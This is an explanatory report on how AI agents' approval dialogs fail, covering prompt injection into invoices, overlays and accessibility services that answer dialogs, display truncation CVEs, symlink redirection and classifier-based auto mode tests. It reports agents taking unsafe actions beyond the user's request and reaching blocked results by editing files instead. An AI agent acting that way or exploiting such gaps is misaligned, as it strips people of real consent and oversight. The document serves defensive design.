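# When an AI agent's approved action is not the one it carries out: failures of confirmation flows and how to prevent them

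## How a confirmation flow works and where it can fail

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to take actions such as running commands, editing files, sending messages, filling in web forms and making payments. Many agents ask a person for permission before taking a consequential action. In a confirmation flow, the agent proposes an action, the person approves or refuses it, and software carries it out if approved. Wang, Li and Tian found this kind of runtime approval in 15 of the 21 production agent systems they examined as of April 2026 (*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, 2026).

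A confirmation flow protects a person only if the action that runs is the one they approved. In *Approval Laundering*, a study of coding agents, Yang Wang (2026) writes this condition as A = A′, where A is the approved action and A′ is the executed action, and argues that it can fail with no attacker present. In one example, a developer approves a command that saves a set of changes to a code repository, but a script in the repository runs before every save and adds all other modified files. The command runs exactly as approved, yet it saves a file the developer never meant to include. A silent mismatch occurs when the executed action differs from the approved one without any warning or refusal.

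### One payment from request to execution

Suppose the owner of a small business asks an agent to pay a supplier's invoice for 480 euros. The agent finds the invoice in the mailbox, reads the amount and the account number, and composes a structured request to the payment software, with fields for the account, the amount, the currency and a reference. Six parts then have to work:

- The agent proposes the payment. It has to take the amount and the account from the right invoice.
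- The description is everything the dialog shows the approver about the payment. It has to match the request field by field, and leave out nothing that would change the approver's mind.
- The dialog is the window, chat message or phone screen that carries the description and collects the answer. It has to reach the approver uncovered and unaltered, and accept an answer from nobody else.
- The approver, here the owner, is the person whose consent the flow asks for. The owner has to compare the description with what they actually owe.
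- The approval record is what the software keeps of the answer. It has to identify this payment, and a "yes" with no amount or account attached does not.
- The executor is the software that sends the money. It has to send what the record describes, once, and find out whether the payment went through.

Real systems often merge these parts. In the coding agents that Wang studied, the model proposes an action, the harness (the software around the model that holds its tools and permissions) checks it against stored rules, a human approves it and a tool executes it. A rule left over from an earlier "always allow" can approve the action without a dialog. The owner in the example might once have allowed all payments to this supplier under 500 euros. That approval came before any particular payment existed, so there is no single approved action to compare with the executed one. Wang therefore asks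 whether each later action falls within the wording of the grant and whether its effects stay within what that wording covered. In the repository example, the action falls within the wording, but its effects go beyond what the wording covered.

Other designs keep the parts separate. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) route every consequential action through a gateway on a different machine from the agent. The gateway rewrites the request in canonical form, a single fixed way of writing an action, so that "480" and "480.00" do not count as two different payments. It then computes the text's digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any character changes. The approver sees a card made from the same text, and the approver's phone signs the digest. The gateway then executes the request it stored, whatever the agent sends later. Kodathala and colleagues sort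 failures by whether they occur in what the person sees, what the person's device signs, or what runs afterwards.

A good deal can go wrong in the executor. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes three faults that can occur when an agent handles an invoice. In the first, the company blocks the vendor after the approval, but the update goes ahead anyway. In the second, a database rule that runs on every update writes a notification that nobody approved. In the third, the reply to a payment request gets lost, and a retry pays the vendor twice. In all three cases, the software can report normal progress at each step.

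Their remedy begins by recording the approved changes before execution and comparing them with the changes that occurred. The result is "exact" if the two lists agree, "diverged" if they differ, and "indeterminate" if the software cannot establish that it has observed every change. If the reply to the 480-euro payment is lost, the result is indeterminate. The money may or may not have left the account, and the executor should check before it tries again.

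### The four conditions of Consent Integrity

Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, gives the most compact statement of what a sound approval requires, under the name Consent Integrity. It has four conditions, which apply to every consequential action. In plain words, and with the payment as the action, they are:

1. Trusted software outside the agent computes the description from the real action. It reads the account and the amount out of the request itself. A sentence that the agent wrote about the payment does not meet this condition, even if the sentence happens to be true.
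2. The description shows the facts that matter for security. Weng wrote the list for coding agents: network destinations, code fetched from the network and then run, reads of passwords and keys, irreversible deletion, gains in privilege, and writes outside the agent's workspace. For a payment the equivalent facts would be the amount, the currency, the destination account and whether the payment repeats.
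3. The description and the answer travel over a trusted path, a channel between the system and the approver that the agent and other programs cannot draw on, cover or answer.
4. Nothing else runs under that approval. If the owner approved 480 euros to one account, then 4,800 euros, or 480 euros to another account, needs a new approval. Making an approval valid only for the exact action approved is binding.

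Meeting one condition does not make up for failing another. If a payment is misdescribed, perfect binding only guarantees that the wrong payment goes through unchanged. Even a complete and truthful description does not help if another program presses the confirmation button instead of the user.

The term "trusted path" is older than AI agents. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as a mechanism for communicating directly with a system's security functions. Only the user or those functions can activate it, and untrusted software cannot imitate it. The key combination that brings up the Windows sign-in screen is a familiar example, because ordinary programs cannot intercept it. An approval question in the agent's own chat window is far from a trusted path, because the agent writes the question and may be able to write the answer.

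The second condition cannot be fully met, because no software can work out what every possible action will do. The standard counterexample is a compiled program of unknown origin. Weng therefore adds an achievable version, in which any action that the analysing software cannot classify is shown to the approver as uninspectable or high-risk, never as safe. Payments are easier to analyse than shell commands because a payment request has only a few fields with fixed meanings. Weng's own prototype covers the analysis and the binding, and assumes the trusted path.

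Two other requirements are easy to overlook. First, the agent must have no way to act outside the confirmation flow, which Weng calls total mediation. An agent that also holds the owner's bank password can pay through the bank's website with no dialog, however well the dialog is designed. Second, each approval must work only once. Read literally, Weng's fourth condition forbids using an approval for a different action but not repeating the same one, so the agent could make the 480-euro payment twice. Kodathala and colleagues separately require each approval to carry a one-time number and an expiry time, and to allow at most one execution. Anyone building a payment flow should treat this rule as part of Weng's fourth condition.

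### Where the idea comes from

Weng adapted these conditions from digital signatures, where the same problem arose decades earlier. A digital signature proves that a key signed certain data, but not that the key's owner saw that data. The missing property is called "What You See Is What You Sign" (WYSIWYS). Cryptomathic's *What is WYSIWYS?* says that two of the company's own people, Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen, coined the term in 1998. *Robust WYSIWYS*, by Josang and Alfayyadh, one of the papers Weng draws on, points out that a signature's security depends on the platform where the signing software runs as well as on the cryptography.

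The slogan is not quite accurate. Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues point out in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS* that a signer never sees the bits that the key signs, only one of their possible representations. They propose a requirement that software could in principle meet, which is that what the signer sees and what any later verifier sees must have the same meaning, even if they look different. For example, a faxed order is still valid if the copy is blurry but complete and unambiguous. In the case of the payment, the owner and the bank must understand the same recipient and amount, the owner from the dialog and the bank from the request.

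Banks tried to build this property into hardware. In *Designed to Fail*, Blom, de Koning Gans and colleagues (2012) studied a card reader that customers of the Dutch bank ABN-AMRO plugged into their computers. The reader had its own small screen, so a customer could check a transfer even on an infected machine. Blom and colleagues give two requirements for such a device: the text on the display must always be part of what the card signs, and the card must sign only after the customer consents. They found that an attacker who controlled the computer could get the card to sign transfers the customer had not approved. They traced the fault to how the design divided responsibilities among the components, not to a programming error. The screen also showed only the number of transfers and the total amount, so the text for the 480-euro payment would have been the same whatever the destination account.

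European payment law now covers that omission. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) contains an article on "dynamic linking", which applies when a bank must verify a customer's identity for a remote payment. The payer must be aware of the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be specific to both, and it becomes invalid if either changes. A separate article lets the bank accept each code only once. Payment providers must also protect the integrity of the displayed information throughout the authentication. For this one kind of action, the rules together come close to Weng's four conditions plus single use. They do not ensure that a payee's name belongs to the account number beside it. The European Parliament's *Payment services deal* describes an agreed reform under which providers will have to check that the two match, and refuse the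 payment if they do not.

Weng considers two differences between agents and card readers essential. The suspect component in the older systems was the computer between the customer and the bank, but with an agent it is often the component that writes the description of the action. The actions themselves are also harder to read. A bank transfer is already close to human-readable, whereas an agent's action may be a line of shell code that hides its effect behind several layers of encoding.

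### How the conditions get broken

Four terms recur in accounts of these failures.

Prompt injection is text in a page, file or message that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. A fraudster might plant a sentence in the supplier's invoice that directs payment to a different account. The agent then proposes paying the 480 euros to the fraudster. The owner can still notice the change if the description shows the new account accurately. But the injected text may also influence how the agent describes the payment, and if the flow relies on that description, the owner loses the chance to notice.

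A time-of-check/time-of-use (TOCTOU) gap is the interval between checking something and acting on it, during which it can change. The term comes from operating-system security. *Mind the Gap* (2025) applies it to agents that read something in one step and act on it in a later step, assuming it hasn't changed. The agent might look up the supplier's account number at 9:00 and compose the payment at 9:05, after an attacker, or a colleague correcting a typo, has edited the supplier's entry.

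UI redress means altering or covering an interface so that a click does something other than what it appears to do. An overlay is a window or page layer placed over another interface, and it may be visible or transparent. A visible overlay could cover the account number in the payment dialog and show the supplier's usual number instead. A transparent overlay could let the owner's tap on a harmless-looking "Next" button pass through to "Approve" underneath.

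An accessibility service is software that has permission to read the screen and operate other programs for the user. These services exist for people with disabilities, such as those who cannot see the screen or use a touchscreen, but some agents use the same permission to operate a phone. If the payment dialog appears on that phone as an ordinary window, the agent can find the "Approve" button and press it. The approval record then looks the same as if the owner had pressed the button.

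### The gap after approval and the gap after looking

Two TOCTOU gaps are easy to confuse, because both end with a correct-looking decision and a wrong result.

The approval-to-execution gap is the time between a person approving an action and the executor carrying it out. If the owner approves the payment at 9:00 and the executor sends it at 9:20 with the day's other transfers, another process can rewrite the pending request in those twenty minutes. The gap's length depends on the system's queue, and it can last hours if someone approves a payment in the evening and it goes out the next morning.

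The observation-to-action gap is the time between an agent's reading of a screen or page and its click or keystroke. It arises when the agent uses the bank's website as a person would. Suppose the agent captures an image of the page and decides to click the supplier in a list of saved payees. If a banner then loads and moves the list down one row before the agent clicks, the click selects a different payee. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) defines the vulnerability in browser agents as a change to the page after the agent's observation, while the chosen action still targets a feature of the page as it was. The gap usually lasts seconds and averaged 6.51 seconds in one desktop test reported in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026).

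In the approval-to-execution gap, the person's knowledge of the payment can go out of date. The remedy is to compare the pending payment with the approval record just before sending it. In the observation-to-action gap, the agent's knowledge of the page can go out of date, so the agent needs to check the page again just before it clicks. A single payment can pass through both gaps, because the agent opens the bank's website and starts clicking after the owner approves. Even if the approval record is correct, the list on the page can change before the agent clicks, and 480 euros can go to the wrong recipient.

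A confirmation flow can also fail when the payment does not change. If the company blocks the supplier at 9:10, the payment at 9:20 still matches the approved one in every field, so a comparison of fields will pass it. Zhang and colleagues catch this by tying each approval to the state of the task at the moment of approval, so that a relevant change in circumstances cancels it.

### Mismatches and bad decisions

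An approver can also make a mistake after reading an accurate description. Suppose the 480-euro invoice is a forgery from a supplier that does not exist. The dialog shows the right amount, account and name from the invoice, the owner approves, and the executor makes exactly that payment. The owner loses 480 euros even though the confirmation flow met all four conditions. Weng puts this kind of loss out of scope, promising a faithful display but leaving open whether people understand it. Kodathala and colleagues also put it out of scope, excluding cases where a person knowingly approves a harmful action that the display presents truthfully.

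Such mistakes are probably common. Wang and colleagues describe users who turn into "OK-button machines" because a single coding task can raise dozens of approval prompts. Fewer prompts and clearer wording may improve users' decisions, but they don't stop a payment from changing after the click. That problem needs a different fix, binding the approval to the payment, which doesn't help an owner who has stopped reading the prompts.

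Comparing the description with the executed action can show whether a failure was in the approver's decision or in the confirmation flow. If the two agree on every fact that matters, and the approver really gave the answer, the failure was in the decision. If the description misstated or left out a fact that mattered, the failure was in the flow. This is called a summary mismatch, and the approver should not be blamed for it.

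The test does not settle every case. An accurate twenty-digit account number may mean nothing to the owner, which is arguably a fault in the description. It is also unclear how to classify repeated requests. Kodathala and colleagues count a flood of approval requests as an attack on the flow and require limits on it, even though each request may be truthful and the final mistake is the approver's. That seems right, since the designer can control how often an agent may ask.

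### Points of failure in the payment example

In each row below, the owner means to pay the supplier 480 euros once. The last column gives the number, from Weng's list, of the condition that fails.

| Point of failure | What the owner sees | What happens | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description misstates the payment | "Pay supplier 480 euros" | The request was for 4,800 euros all along | 1 |
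| Description omits a fact | The correct amount, no account number | 480 euros go to an account the owner has never used | 2 |
| Name and destination differ | The supplier's name | The account belongs to someone else | 2 |
| Overlay covers the dialog | The usual account number, or an unrelated "Next" button | The owner approves a payment hidden underneath | 3 |
| Other software answers the dialog | A dialog that closes by itself, or nothing | The payment goes out with an approval the owner never gave | 3 |
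| Approval record is too vague | One correct request for 480 euros | The same "yes" releases a payment to another supplier | 4 |
| Request changes in the approval-to-execution gap | A correct description at 9:00 | A different amount or account at 9:20 | 4 |
| Page changes in the observation-to-action gap | A correct description | The agent's click selects the next payee in the list | 4 |
| Executor retries after a lost reply | One request for 480 euros | 960 euros leave the account | 4, if it includes single use |
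| Circumstances change after approval | A correct description | The payment goes to a supplier the company has since blocked | None; the approval is out of date |
| Approver makes a bad decision | An accurate description of a forged invoice | Exactly the approved payment goes out | None; the flow worked |

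## Describing the action accurately

Most research on summary mismatches concerns coding agents, which typically act by running shell commands. A shell command is a line of text that specifies which program to run and how. That program may start others, and the command may give little idea of the result.

### How a description goes wrong

An agent can misdescribe its own action even when no attacker is involved. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile a program. The agent proposes a standard command, but what the command deletes depends on a file in the project called a Makefile. The same command deletes only the build folder in one project, but deletes the source code and the repository's history in another. An agent that has not read the Makefile will probably describe the command as a clean-up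 in both cases.

Injected text can also shape the summary, so an attacker can in effect write both the command and the explanation the approver reads. "Lies-in-the-Loop", 2025 work by researchers at the security company Checkmarx, showed that an attacker can forge an agent's approval dialog.

Other mismatches come from the software that displays the command. If a dialog shortens a long command to fit, the approver never sees the end. Harmless padding has a similar effect when it pushes the important part out of view.

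The display and the executor can also interpret the same input differently. An executor often receives a command as a list of strings, with the program's name first and its arguments after it. The software has to turn this list into text to show it to a person, and it may tidy the text as it does so. If the executor still uses the original list, the command it runs is different from the one the approver read.

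### Four display faults in OpenClaw

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, had several faults of this sort in 2026, which are listed in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. In each case, OpenClaw's own software produced the misleading text, so even an honest model would not have prevented the mismatch.

CVE-2026-22168 affected commands that OpenClaw passed to the Windows command interpreter. The approver could see a harmless command while the computer ran it with extra arguments at the end. The audit text left out the same arguments, so a later investigator would have seen nothing odd in it. According to the GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw has Windows system.run approval mismatch on cmd.exe /c trailing arguments* (2026), the fix puts the whole command into canonical form. OpenClaw now uses one shared routine to check a command, match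 it to its approval, and produce the text for execution and audit. The developers also added tests for extra trailing arguments.

CVE-2026-32065 arose because OpenClaw trimmed the spaces around each part of a command, then used the trimmed text both in the approval dialog and to identify the approval, but ran the untrimmed original. Two program names that differed only by a trailing space looked the same in the dialog, so the approver could read the name of one program and start the other. The GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw* (2026) lists version 2026.2.25 as the repaired release and identifies the code change without explaining it. An adequate repair would have to compare the arguments exactly as the executor receives them and make stray spaces visible to the approver.

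CVE-2026-32971 involved wrappers, which are programs that start other programs. OpenClaw's approval dialog could show only the inner command, such as a request for a tool's version number, while the executor ran the wrapper around it. OpenClaw recognised wrappers by file name alone, so an attacker who placed a program with a familiar name on the machine could get it to run under an approval for something harmless. *Node-host approvals could show misleading shell payloads instead of the executed argv* (GitHub Advisory Database, 2026) explains that since version 2026.3.11, OpenClaw has bound each approval to the exact arguments that run and kept the inner command only as a secondary preview.

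CVE-2026-53829 was a truncation fault in OpenClaw. The approval dialog could shorten a very long command while OpenClaw kept the full command for execution, so an approver could see a harmless beginning and approve an ending that was not shown. The official advisory, GHSA-xww8-gqvh-92x9, reproduced in GitLab's *OpenClaw* (2026), lists version 2026.5.18 as the fixed release but does not describe the change. CVE's *Command Truncation in Exec Approval Display* (2026) rates the fault's severity 8.5 out of 10. In June 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known exploitation in the CVE record.

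Binding cannot correct a misdescription, so a truncated display needs a different fix. The system could refuse commands that are too long to show in full, or keep the "Approve" button inactive until the approver has scrolled to the end. Neither ensures that the approver reads several screens of code, which is a good reason to show the command's effects as well as its text.

### Building the description from the real call

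An exact copy of the command can still mislead. It may contain a file name that leads elsewhere, or run a script whose contents the approver has never seen. Weng proposes a separate program, the Consent-Integrity Mediator (CIM), that sits between the agent and the computer and writes the description itself. It works in five steps:

1. Intercept the real call. Every shell command, network request, file write and tool call has to pass through the mediator. An operating-system sandbox closes off the other routes.
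2. Decode it. The mediator strips out padding and instructions that do nothing, fills in variables, and undoes encodings one layer at a time.
3. List its effects. The mediator looks for the security facts in Weng's second condition, such as network destinations, deletions and reads of passwords. If the command runs a local script, the mediator reads the script and analyses it in the same way.
4. Label the agent's own account as untrusted. The dialog may include the agent's explanation, which can tell the approver what the action is for, but it has to appear separately from the mediator's description.
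5. Mark what the mediator cannot analyse. The description calls such an action uninspectable, and the approver has to decide.

In Weng's worked example, the agent describes a command as applying the recommended editor settings, while the mediator describes it as executing code fetched from the network. The dialog also shows the network address, the number of encoding layers removed and the decoded command.

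The third step depends partly on where files come from. When the agent writes a script, the mediator analyses it immediately and reuses the result when the script runs. If a file came from the network, the mediator describes running it as running code from the network. Weng trusts the output of a local build without tracing everything the build tool downloaded, which a malicious software package could exploit.

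CIM prompts only for actions that have a dangerous effect or that it could not analyse. How often other actions run without a prompt depends on a list of trusted tools.

### Weng's test on two collections of commands

Weng tested the prototype on two public collections that other people had compiled. GTFOBins is a community catalogue of ways to abuse ordinary Unix programs, such as by reading protected files, gaining privileges or sending data off the machine. Weng turned its entries into 1,330 commands covering 478 programs. The prototype flagged 90.0% of them, and the rest all passed silently through a tool on the trusted list.

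Flagging a command is a weaker result than describing it. The prototype named a dangerous effect in 405 of the commands (about 30% of the abuses) and marked another 792 (about 60%) as uninspectable. For those 792, an approver would have seen only a warning that the software could not explain the command.

The 133 silent passes also vary in seriousness. In 85, the command wrote to a scratch folder, which the prototype does not count as outside the workspace. In another 19, it wrote to files inside the workspace that become dangerous only when a later step uses them, and in 8 it performed a basic operation such as creating a folder. The other 21 exposed real gaps in the analysis, such as missed ways to launch other programs from a text editor.

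The second collection, tldr-pages, contains 28,798 example commands showing normal use of 6,503 tools. The prototype prompted on 95.9% of them and marked 87.0% as uninspectable, 83.4% only because the tool was not on the trusted list. Weng treats the 87.0% as the better measure of needless interruption, because normal use includes deletions and other actions that deserve a prompt. These figures count each example once, however often people use the tool. Agents tend to run a few familiar tools repeatedly, so someone working with a real agent would probably be prompted on a smaller share of commands, but Weng did not measure this.

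The trusted list contributes to both kinds of error. A command that uses a listed tool runs without a prompt if the analysis finds nothing dangerous in it, while a command that uses an unlisted tool triggers a prompt almost regardless of what it does. Adding a tool to the list removes prompts for its ordinary uses, but also lets through every abuse of it that the analysis misses. With an empty list, silent passes would fall towards zero, but the user would have to answer a prompt for nearly every command.

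Weng concludes that software which only inspects commands before they run can adjust this trade-off but not eliminate it. Weng did reduce the share of GTFOBins commands that the prototype silently passed from 15.0% to 10.0%, by making it detect more writes outside the workspace, more reads of passwords and keys, and commands nested inside other commands.

Weng also built a small set of test cases by hand. The prototype explained 17 of the 22 malicious cases and flagged the other 5, with no false alarms on 10 harmless workflows. An approver who trusted the agent's own account would have approved all 22 malicious cases. Weng warns against relying on this result because Weng wrote both the analysis and the cases. An earlier version had also scored perfectly on its own cases while letting common abuses through.

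Much of the design has not yet been built. The prototype is about 500 lines of Python, and Weng assumed both the interception in step 1 and the trusted path. The tests used no commercial agent and no human approvers. Analysing a command took 0.056 milliseconds on average, but Weng expects the missing parts to cause most of the delay in a complete system.

### Running the command before deciding

Wu and colleagues avoid part of this trade-off by running each command in a sandbox before approval. Their system, Caper, saves a copy of the agent's working environment, cuts off the network and runs the command while recording what it does. It then summarizes the recording in a short report of changed files, attempted connections, output and reads of passwords or keys. A language model compares the report with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result of that same run, so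 the command cannot change between approval and execution. If the model refuses, Caper restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

The most informative test used 102 tasks in which a user asked the agent to run a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task was paired with a safe version that had the same request and command but a harmless tool. The approving model blocked the command in 61.8% of the safe versions without the report and in 1.0% with it. With the report, it also blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks.

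Wu and colleagues also had the model predict the effects from the command and the files it named. Harm remained in only 3.9% of the dangerous tasks, compared with 7.8% for Caper, but the model still blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. In this test, observing the effects mainly reduced false alarms. That is a considerable advantage, because Weng's prototype often had to classify normal commands as uninspectable.

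The timing of the report matters too. YoloFS, a system that Wu and colleagues tested, shows the agent a summary of its changes after each command and leaves it to the agent to undo them. Harm remained in 35.3% of the dangerous tasks. On a broader benchmark, YoloFS did slightly worse than having no approval step, because a password can't be recalled after it has left the machine.

A trial run in a sandbox suits actions that affect only one computer. It cannot show how a bank will respond to a payment request, and restoring the sandbox to its earlier state does not recall a sent email. A malicious program might also detect the sandbox and do nothing harmful until it runs outside it. Neither of the paper's benchmarks included an attack of this kind.

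### Whether approvers understand an accurate description

Very little is known about this. Weng leaves comprehension to future work, and the approver that read Caper's reports was a language model. The closest evidence is a study reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) by Anthropic, the company that makes the coding agent. In the study, 1,053 paid testers answered Claude Code's permission prompts while working on coding tasks. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

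The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The decline looks like fatigue, since people presumably understood the commands no worse at the end than at the start. But even early on they approved about five in six, and the results do not show how often theymisjudged a command they had read and how often they never read it. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had less to lose than someone working on their own project. Anthropic published the results to explain a product change.

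People's self-reports are more flattering. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of those surveyed, 73.0% believed they fully understood what their agents did, although almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent. Of the 107 respondents who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default.

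In their survey, Salerno and colleagues also found that 31.8% of respondents check the file named in a request and 25.2% focus on the command or the title. The most serious effect therefore belongs in the title, in plain words. For example, "Deletes the source folder" is better than "Run clean-up". About three quarters said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, which they can do only if the description makes clear that the action is one of these.

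### How often to ask

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone does not show that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. They may reject plans more often because a plan describes the task in terms they can judge, or because plans come up less often.

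People who see too many prompts also find ways to stop them. In Anthropic's data, 62% of users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Many users had written a rule that allows any Python command, which in practice allows almost anything. Such rules are in effect personal lists of trusted tools, and they have the same weakness as Weng's.

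A designer can instead place the prompts more carefully. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a scheduling problem. Each check takes some of the user's time, but a mistake that goes unnoticed until the end can mean repeating the whole task. The paper's model places checkpoints to minimize the total expected time. In a study with 48 participants, 81% preferred these intermediate checks to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time.

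Those participants were repairing an agent's ordinary mistakes, with no attacker involved, and the model measures only the time spent. The model fits a travel booking that the user can still edit. A bank transfer may have no "redo" step, so a payment flow needs a prompt just before the money moves, even if a time-saving schedule would leave it out.

Showing users fewer prompts does not necessarily improve their answers. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group decided whether to approve each action individually. Another group set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private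 data.

The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the group that used them blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions when the agent was about to act. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. Yan had checked each action's category in advance, and the prompts described the action without recommending approval, so the agent's requests were not disguised. The two designs differed in several ways, so the study cannot show which feature led people to approve more.

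These studies suggest reserving confirmation prompts for actions that are hard to undo or that go beyond the user's request. A prompt could also show which part of the action the user did not ask for. None of the studies tested such wording, but it would give the approver information that Yan's participants had to work out for themselves.

### Letting a classifier answer the prompt

Another way to reduce prompts is to have a model answer most of them, as Claude Code does in its "auto mode". According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive terminal sessions on every plan start in this mode from version 2.1.283, unless the user or an administrator has chosen another.

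Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which actions that only read or search run without a check. So do edits to files inside the project, because the user can review those later. Most other actions go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block them. A fast first stage flags anything suspicious, and a slower second stage reasons about what the first flagged. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes to a person.

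The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot lead the classifier to a bad decision, and removes the results of earlier actions because they may contain injected text. This goes further than Weng's fourth step, in which a human approver still sees the agent's account, marked with a warning label.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the most severe independent test. The test used 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as cancelling old jobs or deleting old files, and many were vague about which items the user meant. Items the agent was allowed to touch sat next to similar ones it had to leave alone. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 were unsafe.

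| Test of auto mode | Dangerous cases | What got through |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, internal sessions | 52 real actions that went beyond the user's instructions | 17% |
| Anthropic, tester study | The 1,053 clearly dangerous prompts shown to the testers | 11% |
| Ji and colleagues | 142 unsafe actions in maintenance tasks | 81.0% |
| Wu and colleagues | 102 tasks with harm hidden inside a tool | Harm in 62.7% of tasks |

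Most of the spread comes from the choice of cases. In the tester study, the danger was plain from the command, and the classifier did far better than the testers. Ji and colleagues deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, and warn against comparing their 81.0% directly with Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic has also strengthened the classifier since their test in April 2026. The 17% is uncertain because it is based on about nine misses.

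Part of the 81.0% comes from actions that the classifier never examined. File edits made up 36.8% of the 253 actions, and 51 unsafe edits got through unexamined. When the usual command for a job was missing, the agent often achieved the same result by editing the file that listed the jobs or stored items. A check that covers only shell commands would miss these edits. Of the actions it did examine, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

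In most of the misses Anthropic examined in its own system, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks for a pull request to be cleaned up has not agreed to overwrite the project's history. A more accurate description of the action would not settle such a case, because only the user knows what they meant. When the scope of a request is unclear, the confirmation flow should prompt the user to clarify it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

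Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. The classifier may have contributed only a little to this result, because the success rate averaged 0.09% with permission checks off. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about agent security, responded that he wanted more independent confirmation.

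With automatic approval, the user also usually sees no description before an action runs, so it is even more important that the classifier has an accurate one. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found sizeable gaps in transparency and user control.

Wu and colleagues tested auto mode in Claude Code, then replaced its classifier with Caper and kept the same models. With a report of what each command had done, the share of tasks that ended in harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. They used other companies' models as both agent and classifier, so the 62.7% does not measure the product as Anthropic ships it.

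## Showing the real destination

Even an exact description of a command can leave the approver unsure what will change, because most actions refer to things by name. Software has to look up file paths, email contacts, saved payees and web addresses before it can act on them, a step called resolution. If the dialog shows only the name, the approver may unknowingly approve a target they would have refused.

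### How a link redirects an edit

A symbolic link, or symlink, is a file that holds the location of another file or folder. When a program opens the link, the operating system opens that other file or folder. Links have ordinary uses, such as sharing one settings file among several projects. Git, the software most developers use to store and share code, copies links along with a project's other files, so a project downloaded from a stranger can contain links the stranger chose.

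Suppose a downloaded project contains what looks like a settings file but is really a link to the list of keys that grant access to the developer's computer. The agent asks permission to edit the settings file, the developer agrees, and the agent writes the new text to the list of keys. The dialog showed the correct name for the link but not the file it pointed to.

The weakness is much older than AI agents. It has its own number in a public catalogue of software flaws, and GCVE's *CWE-61* lists 327 vulnerabilities that refer to it.

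### Six coding assistants with the same weakness

*GhostApproval*, published by the cloud security company Wiz on 8 July 2026, tested six coding assistants on projects containing such links. In the main test, the developer asked the agent to follow the project's instructions, which called for a change to what appeared to be a settings file. All six assistants could be led to write outside the project, but their confirmation flows failed in three different ways.

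Claude Code, Cursor and Google Antigravity asked for approval but showed the link's name instead of the file it led to. Wiz found this clearest in Claude Code, where the model's reasoning identified the real target but the dialog named only the settings file. The post quotes the same sentence of reasoning for Claude Code and for Augment, another of the six, so the exact wording may belong to only one of them. The software that builds the description can ask the operating system where a link leads. Copying the model's remark into the dialog would be a mistake, because the model might not make the remark next time.

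Amazon Q Developer and Windsurf wrote the file before the user had decided whether to allow the edit. Amazon Q then offered an "Undo" button, and Windsurf offered "Accept" and "Reject", but undoing or rejecting the edit only reversed a change that had already taken effect. An attacker whose key is in the login list for even a minute can log in during that time, and restoring the list afterwards does not log them out.

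Augment showed no prompt at all, and it followed links both when writing and when reading. In one test, Wiz made a link to a file of fake cloud credentials and asked the agent whether the project contained any keys. Augment read the file, which was outside the project, and displayed its contents in the chat.

These failures need different fixes. Showing the real target in the confirmation dialog would have helped users of the first three tools. It would have come too late in Amazon Q and Windsurf, and Augment had no dialog.

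Writing first and asking later can be acceptable for edits inside a project under version control, because the developer can review and reverse them. But the software has to use the resolved target to decide whether an edit is inside the project. If it uses only the name, a link in the project can send the edit to a file outside it, where the change may not be easy to reverse.

### What the vendors repaired

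| Tool | Failure Wiz reported | CVE number | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Prompt showed the link's name | None listed | Resolves links and warns; the starting date is in dispute |
| Cursor | Prompt showed the link's name | CVE-2026-50549 | Version 3.0 |
| Google Antigravity | Prompt showed the link's name | Pending in July 2026 | Fix deployed 22 May 2026 |
| Amazon Q Developer | Wrote first, then offered "Undo" | CVE-2026-12958 | Language server 1.69.0, deployed 27 May 2026 |
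| Windsurf, now Devin Desktop | Wrote first, then offered "Accept" and "Reject" | None listed | Edit tools refuse to write through links since 1 August 2026 |
| Augment | No prompt | None listed | No fix for links named in release notes from 30 July to 24 November 2026 |

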